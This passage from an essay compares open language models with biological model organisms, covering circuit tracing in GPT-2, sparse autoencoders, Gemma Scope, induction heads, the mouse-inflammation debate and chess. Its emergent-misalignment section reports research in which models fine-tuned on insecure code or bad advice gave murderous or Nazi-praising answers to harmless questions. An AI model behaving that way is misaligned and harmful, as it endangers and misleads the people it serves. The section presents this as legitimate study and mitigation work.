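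Without GPT-2, the original paper would probably have come out a little later on a different model. EleutherAI had already published its GPT-Neo models, and a Stanford team had shown that outsiders could retrain GPT-2 at this size. The later work depended more on everyone using the same model. A head's position in the circuit is specific to one set of weights, so a new method can be checked against the published heads only on that copy of GPT-2. This is the best evidence among the four cases that a standard model helps beyond giving researchers access to a model. But some of the benefit came from sharing a task. Its sentences work on any competent English model, so the sparse autoencoder team could run it on Pythia.

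Wang and colleagues compare their approach to work on model organisms and expect detailed study of one model to reveal things that are true of others. Their expectation doesn't establish that circuits recur across models, and a quick look at GPT-2 medium suggested something more complicated there.

### Sparse autoencoders, nineteen days apart

The sparse autoencoder paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), mainly used the 70-million and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, which EleutherAI had released that spring. Four of its five contributors listed affiliations with EleutherAI, a training programme called MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre or the non-profit Apollo Research. The fifth listed no institution, and none of the five listed a large AI company.

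Their autoencoder is a small network with two steps. Let x be the list of activations at some point in the model, which has 512 numbers in the smaller Pythia. The autoencoder computes

- c = ReLU(Mx + b), the strength of each feature
- x̂ = Mᵀc, an attempt to rebuild x from those features

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the table of numbers M and the list b so as to minimise

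‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second is α times the sum of all the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger α leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

To check whether the features meant anything, the team had GPT-4 describe each one from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five features in one early layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so the descriptions were far from perfect. On average, the features scored higher than those from older methods in the early layers, but barely higher in the last one. Some features were very clear, such as one that responded only to apostrophes. Removing it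 mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

Cunningham and colleagues posted the paper on 15 September 2023. On 4 October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which applied the same basic method to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

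The outsiders clearly kept pace with a well-funded company. But because the two results came out so close together, the open model brought the basic finding forward by less than three weeks. Anthropic didn't need Pythia, and the outsiders could probably have managed without it too, because a one-layer model takes little compute to train.

The idea was also already available. Cunningham and colleagues built on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, one of their co-authors, and on mathematics that neuroscientists had applied to vision in the 1990s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding. When two groups reach the same result within weeks of each other, each would usually have reached it without the other.

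Pythia mattered more for how far people could trust the result than for how soon it came. Anthropic's model was a one-layer network built for research, while Pythia had several layers and anyone could download it along with the team's code, so a sceptic could rerun the experiment. Two groups with different models, code and employers are also less likely to have made the same mistake.

### Emergent misalignment, from GPT-4o to small open models

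The third finding began on a closed model. Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, was studying whether language models can describe their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security holes. Nothing in the data labelled the code as unsafe.

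When the researchers asked the resulting model to rate its alignment, it answered 40 out of 100. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, some of its answers were murderous or praised the Nazis. Training on a narrow fault had changed the model's behaviour in general, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reproduces the public announcement of the finding, dated 25 February 2025. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, and Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set. The researchers also saw the effect in open models, including a Qwen model for writing code. The effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked to answer in code.

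Four months later, in June 2025, Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London published a version that was much easier to study. They trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the method worked in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent in 99% of them.

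Turner and colleagues also made the change to the model very small. Fine-tuning normally alters large tables of weights. Turner and colleagues instead kept the original table W fixed and added the product of one column of numbers and one row, making the new table W + uvᵀ. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, so researchers who want to know what changed inside the model have much less to search.

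OpenAI had its own explanation in the same month. Wang and colleagues, who worked there, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice:

1. They ranked the features by how much more active each one became, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether it would start to misbehave.
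3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and checked that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

The researchers named the strongest feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned such characters from its original training text and that the bad advice strengthened them. They also found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code.

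Outsiders produced a comparable result on open models at about the same time. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who used models similar to Turner's and calculated the average difference between the models' activations on misaligned answers and on ordinary ones. Adding this difference to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them less misaligned.

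The discovery did not require open weights, because customers can fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. A first explanation did not require them either, because OpenAI could examine the inside of its own model. But without open models, OpenAI's explanation of what happens inside would have been the only one, and nobody else could have tested it.

Much of the later work would have been impossible on GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for persona features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a public training dataset for text that activates these features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Outsiders can't do the same search for GPT-4o because OpenAI keeps its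 training text secret.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran into the same limit in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They saved a checkpoint of each open model every five training steps and found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. Stopping training early therefore usually prevented it. OpenAI's service gave them no such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they could only train it more gently, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

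Their results also cast doubt on how general the effect is. It appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed it with both random seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Turner's much smaller models were trained on bad advice instead of code, which may explain part of the difference. It can't easily explain all of it, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect was even more closely linked to model size when they trained on medical text.

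*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Open models let researchers run many experiments within months, and also the checks that showed some early conclusions were too simple. But in November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the cause of the broad effect as contested.

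### Induction heads, found first inside a company

Anthropic had first described induction heads in its own tiny models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022) argued that these heads may account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text.

Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" once and the word "Ada" appears again. Two heads work together to predict "Lovelace":

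1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Lovelace" now carries the information that it followed "Ada".
2. The induction head, at the second "Ada", searches for words that followed "Ada" before. It finds "Lovelace" and raises its probability.

The team measured how well a model used context by comparing its prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the team changed the models' design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced their ability to use context.

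This work took 34 transformers, dozens of checkpoints of each, and more than 50,000 experiments in which the team disabled an attention head. No outsider could have done it on a public model family in early 2022, because GPT-2 had only one checkpoint per model and Pythia wasn't released until a year later. A well-equipped company made the finding first because it could train whatever models it needed. Even so, Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for large models mainly correlational.

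Outsiders then built on the result using open models. In November 2022, the team that traced the GPT-2 circuit confirmed that two of the circuit's heads were induction heads, using Anthropic's test, which feeds a model the same random tokens twice. Unexpectedly, these heads passed on the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the next word. In 2025, Sean Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous word, the first half of the induction pair, across Pythia's checkpoints and seeds.

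Other researchers who wanted to know how induction heads form trained small models of their own. Public checkpoints come from training that has already happened, so they are little help to someone who wants to change one part of the setup and train again. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used small models trained on a task where accuracy stays near 50% for a while and then jumps to 99.99% as the heads appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified both the task and the transformer until they could prove how training proceeds. In their setting, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

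Open models therefore did not speed up this discovery, but they let other people confirm within eight months that the heads exist outside Anthropic's models.

### Tools that belong to one family

None of these cases required much equipment at first, but that changed as researchers moved to larger models. The dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues tested on the names task were trained on about 7 million sets of activations. A year later, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) typically used 8 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The paper also points out that the leading work on modern models often used proprietary ones, which made the work hard for others to build on.

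In response, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 with over 30 million features in total. They cover three places in every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 22 petabytes of activations.

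A university group that wanted the same tools for another model the size of Gemma 2 9B would need to collect that model's activations, which fill about 100 tebibytes for one place in one layer, by Lieberum and colleagues' figures. A determined group could manage one such collection, but Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so covering three places in each takes 126 collections, and tracing a computation from start to finish may require all of them. A group that chooses Gemma 2 can download the finished autoencoders in an afternoon.

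Most users would never have paid that cost themselves, so multiplying it by the number of users would overstate the saving. Without the release, they would have looked at a single layer, used a smaller model or worked on something else. The release matters more for the experiments it makes possible than for the money it saves.

These tools fit only the weights they were trained on, so Google had to start again when it replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced on 19 December 2025, covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first version, and its tools have more than a trillion parameters in total.

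*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's note to other researchers, lists tools for every layer of ten models, a basic and a chat version in each of five sizes. Besides sparse autoencoders, the team supplied transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside part of a layer using sparse features and so make it easier to follow a computation through several steps. The team also used a newer training method that corrects some flaws researchers had found in the first release. The new models needed new tools, but the team could still use what had been learned about building the old ones.

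Other people have begun to build on the new set: *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, used it within about five months. But Google has since released Gemma 4, and the same team says it has given lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, whose usefulness researchers now dispute. Laboratories that depend on such suites therefore can't assume that there will be a third suite.

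Neuronpedia, the open platform for looking up features, is closer to the databases that fly and worm biologists use. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its backers include Anthropic and several charitable funds. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other internal directions, read the text that activates each one, and strengthen a feature to see how the model's answers change. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models.

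Unlike FlyBase, which covers fruit flies, Neuronpedia lists tools for many model families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and three generations of Gemma. Its autoencoders for Gemma 4 come from an individual contributor, David Chanin. Researchers who move to a new family keep the same website, software and way of describing features. This makes it easier to change models, so researchers have less reason to all choose the same one.

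### What the cases leave open

People can reconstruct the dates of all four findings because the findings became well known. Nobody writes the history of failed projects, such as a student's year spent tracing a circuit in GPT-2 that led nowhere. These four cases would therefore look the same even if open models had also encouraged a lot of fruitless work. Histories of fruit fly research have the same weakness.

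The field was also growing. Barez and colleagues describe how interest in the internal workings of models increased and separate research communities came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". With more researchers, the gaps between papers would have shortened even if each researcher had used a different model. The four-month gap between the first emergent misalignment paper and its follow-ups may be due as much to the number of interested researchers as to Qwen.

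A better test would compare changes in two groups, as economists did for DuPont's mice. Gemma Scope would be hard to use for this because Google released the larger Gemma 2 models only weeks before the tools and the smallest one alongside them, leaving almost no earlier period to measure. Gemma Scope 2 suits the test better because Google released most of the Gemma 3 models in March 2025, nine months before the tools. Qwen 3, which Alibaba released in April 2025 in several similar sizes, could serve as the comparison group.

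Researchers could count papers that examine the internals of each family, before and after the release. They would also need to count other uses, such as prompting, because Gemma might simply have become more popular. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | April–December 2025 | January–September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on Gemma 3's internals | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
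| Papers on Qwen 3's internals | 40 | 80 | 2 times |
| Other papers that use Gemma 3 | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Other papers that use Qwen 3 | 400 | 480 | 1.2 times |

Work on Gemma's internals tripled while work on Qwen's doubled, a ratio of 1.5. But other uses of Gemma also grew more than other uses of Qwen, by a ratio of 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2), and the tools can't have caused that difference. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, so the estimated effect of the release is 20% more papers on Gemma's internals.

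The comparison assumes that Qwen researchers got no similar help, but Neuronpedia now lists several sets of tools for Qwen models, including one from Alibaba. Anyone running the test would have to find out when each set was released and stop the comparison when a good substitute appeared, or they would underestimate the effect. Papers also take months to write, which leaves little time to measure a difference. With only one model family in each group, a single popular course or workshop that happened to use Gemma could produce the whole result. Adding Llama, OLMo and earlier releases would help.

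As with the DuPont mice, some of the extra papers might replace work on other model families, so researchers would also have to check whether that work declined at the same time.

Gemma 2 allows a smaller test of how tools influence research. Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on only layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27-billion-parameter model. If later papers on that model concentrate on these three layers, even when they don't use sparse autoencoders, then the available tools have influenced which layers researchers study.

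More papers need not mean earlier findings. A more direct measure would be the time between the first report of a new behaviour, such as emergent misalignment, and the first published explanation that held up when tested by intervening on the model's internals. If shared tools speed up research, that delay should be shorter in model families that already had them when the behaviour was reported. There may be too few such behaviours for a reliable answer yet, but each new one adds a case that wasn't selected because the research succeeded.

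## How standard organisms misled researchers

A shared organism can bring findings sooner and still mislead researchers, because a finding is much less useful if it holds only in that species. Biologists have documented many such cases, for different reasons. Some standard species lack the process that researchers want to understand, for example, while others have changed during their years in the laboratory. Findings about language models sometimes fail in comparable ways, but biologists have had longer to work out why and what to do about it.

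### Species chosen for convenience

Developmental biologists prefer species that grow quickly and turn out much the same every time. Bolker (1995), in *Model systems in developmental biology*, argued that species with these practical advantages also tend to share other traits, so the standard species are a small and biased sample. Too many of them have rapid, highly *canalised* development, so the embryo reaches the same form even if its genes or surroundings vary somewhat. Biologists who study only these species could easily underestimate how much the environment shapes a growing animal.

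Cell divisions in the worm *C. elegans* hardly vary from one individual to the next. This is the worm's most useful feature, but it isn't typical even of nematodes, since the early divisions vary much more in some marine species.

Adding more species doesn't necessarily correct a biased sample. If biologists find the same thing in the fly, the worm and the zebrafish, it may be true of animals in general, or only of animals that develop fast enough to suit a laboratory. Agreement among standard species is therefore weak evidence about traits related to why biologists chose them. It is much better evidence about how cells read the genetic code, which has little to do with how convenient an animal is to study.

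Early genome research was similarly biased toward small, simple genomes, which were easier to work with. *From few to many* (Nery, Daros and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers' view of genomes changed once sequencing became cheap. Plant genomes range from 82 million DNA letters in a carnivorous bladderwort to 150 billion in the Japanese herb *Paris japonica*, over 1,800 times as many. Whole-genome duplication, rare among the standard species apart from *Arabidopsis*, turned out to be widespread in plants and to have happened repeatedly in fish.

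Habit also influences which species researchers study. For *Drivers of Taxonomic Bias in Ecology and Evolution*, Pollo and Kasumovic (2026) surveyed 868 people who study animal behaviour. A supervisor, employer or collaborator had usually picked the species, except in recent work by researchers with permanent jobs. Only about 5% of the people they emailed completed the survey, so the exact figures may not be typical. But a species that one generation chose for practical reasons could become the next generation's default in this way.

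### Phenomena the standard species lacks

Most land plants live in partnership with soil fungi. The fungus grows into the root and supplies phosphate and other minerals, and the plant feeds it sugars and fats. *Arabidopsis* doesn't do this, because its ancestors lost the partnership along with many of the genes for it. Botanists had better genetic tools for *Arabidopsis* than for any other plant, but they could study it for decades and learn almost nothing directly about how most plants get much of their phosphate. To study the partnership, they had to develop other species as model organisms, such as the small legumes *Medicago truncatula* and *Lotus japonicus*.

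Anyone who already knows about the partnership can see that *Arabidopsis* is the wrong plant for studying it. The greater danger is that researchers come to think a process is unimportant because the species they all study manages without it. This may have happened with regeneration. Russell and colleagues point out that none of the standard species is especially good at it.

*Arabidopsis* has still been a good model for many other things. Sabina Leonelli, interviewed for Big Biology's *Life in the lab*, says that letting one flowering weed represent all plants is potentially very problematic, but that discoveries about its daily rhythms and cell signalling have extended even to animals. Its lack of the partnership eventually became useful too. Biologists identified genes that the partnership requires by comparing the genomes of plants that had kept it with those of plants that had lost it.

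### Changes in the laboratory

Nearly all worm laboratories use a strain called N2, which descends from worms collected in compost near Bristol, England, in 1951. The strain lived on laboratory dishes for well over a decade before anyone froze a stock. N2 worms feed alone, spread out over the bacteria they eat, whereas most wild strains clump together at the edge, where the bacteria are thickest.

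In 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference between solitary and social worms to a single amino acid in the protein made by the gene *npr-1*. The variation looked natural, but in 2009 Bargmann, Patrick McGrath and their colleagues showed that the solitary version had arisen in the laboratory. The field's reference animal had a mutation that affects how it feeds and whether it gathers with other worms.

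The mutation also changes how worms respond to oxygen, which can affect experiments that seem unrelated to social behaviour. For example, N2 worms survive a harmful bacterium better than worms without a working *npr-1* gene. One group attributed this to the gene's influence on immunity, but another found that behaviour explained the difference. N2 worms tend to leave the bacteria, while the others stay because they prefer the low oxygen there.

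Laboratory conditions can mislead researchers even without a mutation. Bolker (2024), in *The Role of Biological Plasticity in Model-based Translational Research*, reports that mice raised under the usual hygiene rules never develop a fully mature immune system, but that laboratory mice carried in the womb of a wild mouse do. Ordinary rodent feed contains soya compounds that act like oestrogen. When researchers switched laboratory rats to a soya-free diet, the rats became obese, possibly because the strains had adapted to soya over generations.

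### An unusual ancestry

A female fruit fly places RNA from a gene called *bicoid* at the front end of each egg before laying it. The egg makes a protein from this RNA, and the protein is most concentrated at the front and thins out towards the back. Different concentrations switch on different genes, which helps determine where the head and thorax form. If the mother lacks *bicoid*, the embryo develops neither. Textbooks made the *bicoid* system a standard example of how a gradient of one substance can lay out a body.

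When biologists looked for *bicoid* in other insects, they mostly didn't find it. Beetles, wasps and even mosquitoes lack it. It evolved from a copy of an older gene in the group of flies that includes *Drosophila* and the housefly. In the wasp *Nasonia*, RNA from a different gene, *orthodenticle*, does a similar job.

Whether the fly misled researchers therefore depends on what they concluded from it. Wasp mothers also mark one end of the egg with RNA, but they don't use the same set of genes. Someone who searched other insects only for *bicoid* would have missed what those insects share with the fly.

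A shared gene can be misleading too. Athéa and Heck describe a single-celled relative of animals, *Salpingoeca rosetta*, that has a version of a gene important for synapses, the contacts between nerve cells. The protein it makes has kept the recognisable parts but sits in the nucleus and does unrelated work. In *Animal Models of Human Disease*, Green discusses this kind of mistake, the "modeler's phylogenetic fallacy", which is assuming that two species work the same way because they share an ancestor.

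### Do mice respond to inflammation as people do?

In these cases biologists eventually agreed on what had gone wrong. With mice and inflammation, they disagreed about whether anything had.

Severe burns, injuries and infections can cause inflammation throughout the body. By 2013 doctors had tested drugs for this inflammation in nearly 150 clinical trials on critically ill patients, and every trial had failed. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, asked whether relying on mice might be part of the reason.

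They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with serious injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a little endotoxin, a bacterial poison. For each condition they also had data from 16 treated and 16 untreated mice. They then compared the species in three steps:

1. They listed the genes whose activity at least doubled or halved in people, about 5,500 in all.
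2. They kept the 4,918 for which they had also measured a mouse counterpart.
3. They took each gene's largest change in each condition and compared these changes between conditions and species.

In people, burns and injuries had nearly the same effects on gene activity. The squared correlation (R²) was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between mice and people, R² was never above 0.09, and only 47 to 63% of genes changed in the same direction, where chance alone would give 50%. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice, compared with one to six months or more in patients.

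In *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Takao and Miyakawa (2015) analysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. They considered only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77 to 93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68.

The correlations look further apart than they are, because squaring a number below one makes it smaller. An R² of 0.09 is a correlation of 0.3. But the percentages of genes that changed in the same direction are directly comparable, and there the choice of genes makes the difference. An invented example shows how:

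| Genes | Number | Same direction in mice | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in people and mice | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Change only in people | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| All that change in people | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

In the second row, the mice don't really respond. Their measurements still move slightly up or down by chance, so half of the measurements match the human direction. Seok and colleagues' method gives the bottom row, and Takao and Miyakawa's gives the top row.

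Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Seok and colleagues asked whether genes that change in patients change in the same way in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa looked only at genes that change in both species and asked whether they change in the same direction. This selection did not guarantee a high score, because a gene's activity could rise in people, fall in mice and still qualify. If the directions were unrelated, with as many rises as falls, only about half the genes would have matched. Takao and Miyakawa had therefore found a real similarity between mice and people.

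But the selection also excluded every gene that responded in patients and not in mice, and a mouse that lacks those responses is a poor stand-in for a patient. The selection also requires human data, so a researcher who has only a mouse and a promising drug can't tell which of the mouse's genes it would include.

Seok and colleagues had anticipated the objection that starting from genes that changed in humans biased the comparison against mice, so they repeated it with genes that had changed in mice. The human conditions still agreed closely with each other (R² = 0.88), while the correlations for the mouse genes rose only slightly, to 0.22 at most.

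Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, applied Takao and Miyakawa's method to more of the data and found that 121 of 137 comparisons were statistically significant. Because almost every comparison passed, the test couldn't help researchers decide which mouse experiments to trust. Weidner and colleagues therefore tried to avoid selecting genes by using the measurements for all of them. They grouped the genes into known inflammatory pathways and checked how well the pathways that changed in one study predicted those that changed in another.

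The average score was 61% between two human studies and 48% between a human study and a mouse study, which was 19% better than chance. Scores varied widely among the mouse studies. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or infected by puncturing the gut, scored 62% against most of the human studies, about the same as the human studies scored against one another. Mice given a bacterial toxin by mouth, or pneumonia bacteria through the windpipe, did not match at all.

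This answer seems the most useful because it helps researchers choose which experiments to prefer, instead of judging the mouse itself. It needs confirmation, though, because Weidner and colleagues had only nine mouse studies and identified the good ones after seeing the results, so some may have matched partly by luck.

None of the three analyses shows how mice compare with people in other tissues, because the comparison of patients and mice relied on blood cells. The injuries also differed in size. Burns covered 53% of the body in the typical patient but 25% in the mice, since few mice would survive larger burns without intensive care. Mice also tolerate endotoxin far better than people do. It takes 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram to kill mice of most strains, while 0.00003 milligrams per kilogram can send a person into shock.

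Even so, the commentary *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* cited the 2013 result as a reason to expect equally poor agreement in every other field. This repeats the original mistake in reverse, because it assumes that a result about one disease applies to all diseases.

### What biologists do about it

Athéa and Heck argue that an organism is a valid model only for a particular question. They find it hard to defend a mouse as a model of a whole patient, but easier to defend a mutant mouse as a model of certain cell changes or symptoms. Seok and colleagues suggest first describing the disease in patients in molecular detail, then judging an animal by how much of that detail it reproduces.

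Researchers can sometimes make the animal a better match for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms and Manipulation* notes that most discussions concern how laboratory work makes organisms less representative, and largely overlook that it can also make them more so. *Promoting validation and cross-phylogenetic integration in model organism research* (Cheng, Burdine and colleagues, 2022) recommends more work on "humanised" animals, in which a human gene replaces the animal's own version. This lets researchers test what a patient's rare mutation does to the gene, although a human gene in a mouse still works alongside thousands of mouse genes.

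Comparing several species helps researchers separate what is general from what is peculiar to one. The singing mouse's calls are too unusual for biologists to learn much about other animals from them alone, but combined with studies of zebra finches, vervet monkeys and people, they help explain how animals exchange calls in general. Bolker's 1995 argument suggests that at least one species in such a comparison should be slow, variable or otherwise inconvenient.

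Other biologists begin with a question and then look for a suitable animal, as August Krogh recommended. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, researchers used hamsters to study transmission and vaccines because the virus spreads between them through the air. People often quote Krogh to justify relying on a few convenient species, but Averof and Sinigaglia (2020), in *Introduction to emerging systems*, point out that he wanted biologists to study more species.

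Cheaper sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR have made it much easier to add new research organisms. Convenience can bias the choice of these organisms too. Biologists want to know how diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, build their intricate glass shells. Yet according to Russell and colleagues, the two species with the best-described genomes are small and simple, and one of them makes no clear pattern.

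Researchers can also vary the conditions within a single species. Bolker advises them to "standardize, but not too much", for example by spreading an experiment over different environments. This makes small effects harder to detect, but the effects they do detect are more likely to appear elsewhere.

All of these remedies reduce the benefits of sharing. Someone who switches from mice to naked mole-rats, which rarely get cancer, loses most of the antibodies and genetic tools available for mice. A partial solution is to keep several standard species for different purposes. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard (2022), in *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, recommend the worm for studying contacts between cells, the fly for pattern formation and the zebrafish for organ development.

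Some critics doubt that any of this will be enough for medicine. In *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018) argue that most animal models are bound to fail. In December 2022, American law stopped strictly requiring animal tests before human drug trials. The critics' argument applies most strongly to predicting how a drug will affect patients, and much less to discoveries like the worm's cell-death genes, which biologists later checked in human cells.

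### Chess, the fruit fly of AI

AI researchers had a standard system long before language models. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Chess had simple rules and a clear winner, and people thought it required intelligence. Some early researchers hoped to learn how people think by building a machine that played well.

The winning programs worked quite differently from people. A program listed its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scored each final position with a simple formula, mostly by counting pieces, and chose the move with the best outcome if the opponent also played well. This method is called *minimax*. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means scoring 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Programs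 can skip lines of play that could not change the decision, which in the best case leaves about 2 × 35³ positions, or 86,000.

Faster computers let chess programs search deeper, which reliably won more games. During the 1970s, programs that searched nearly every move overtook those that considered only a few sensible ones, as strong players do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

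The historian Nathan Ensmenger argued in a 2012 article, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, that this success narrowed the field. He drew on Kohler's account of how Morgan's group had narrowed its subject to suit the fly. In Ensmenger's view, tournaments rewarded deeper minimax search, and researchers paid less attention to how people choose a move or learn from experience. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, had made a similar complaint about computer chess in 1997. He wrote that if geneticists had focused on breeding flies for racing since 1910, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

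The best reply comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning, general methods that benefit from more computing power, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. If he is right, researchers learned something true and important about AI in general from chess, and many were disappointed only because they had wanted a different answer.

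Sutton's reply is convincing about search, but chess research was slow to show the value of learning, because for decades a deeper search was the surer way to win the next tournament. Researchers made more progress on learning with Go, which has far more possible moves and no simple formula for scoring a position. Deep minimax search worked badly in Go, so they had to try other methods. In 2016, a program that combined neural networks with a more selective search beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Learning also worked in chess. A year later, the program's successor, AlphaZero, taught itself chess by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

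## Whether findings carry over from one model to another

Researchers who discover something in GPT-2 or Qwen can't tell from that model alone whether it holds in others, just as nobody could have learned from chess alone that deep search would do badly in Go. But they can often repeat the experiment on a second model. Several groups have done this with new seeds, larger models from the same family, and models from other developers. Broad accounts of what a model does have usually held up better than details of which parts do it. The best-known exception involves Qwen, the most widely used open family.

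### What counts as the same mechanism

Two models can match in some respects and not in others. Suppose head 1 in layer 3 of a model attends to the previous word. All the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so we have no reason to expect head 1 to do this job in a second model, even one with the same design and data. Neurophysiologists have a similar problem with nerve cells, and sort them by properties such as function, connections, timing and active genes. Trott adapts this approach to language models and proposes five kinds of correspondence.

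| Kind | What matches | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the parts do | Both models have heads that look up what followed the last occurrence of a word |
| Position | Where the parts are | These heads are in layer 3 of both models, or about halfway up each |
| Development | When they appear in training | They form after each model has processed about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | How they interact with other parts | They depend on heads in an earlier layer that attend to the previous word |
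| Configuration | Their geometric arrangement | Words for animals form a similar pattern in both models' activations |

Trott considers only a match in function strictly necessary. The other kinds of match make it more convincing that two mechanisms are the same. Induction heads, the subject of the first four examples, match in all four ways across models of many sizes, although their positions match only in relative terms.

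Even when two models perform the same function, they may use different methods. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the example of models that all learn to sort a list but may not all use the same algorithm. They note that experiments on toy models have found several algorithms for the same task. So a safety researcher who can stop a behaviour in one model by disabling one step may be unable to stop it that way in another, because the second model may not use that step.

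### Different seeds

The smallest change a researcher can make is to train the same design again from a new seed. Trott used the nine extra seeds of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Trott gave each model sentences from ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that goes from token i to token j, a head's score on a sentence of n tokens is the average

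R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] ÷ (n − 1)

A head with a score of 0.8 directs 80% of its attention to the previous token on average.

In all four model sizes, the highest score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes they showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers.

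The agreement in timing is easy to overrate. Every Pythia model processes the same number of tokens per step and trains on the same collection of text, so another model family might follow a different schedule. The early checkpoints are also far apart, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how the models use the result.

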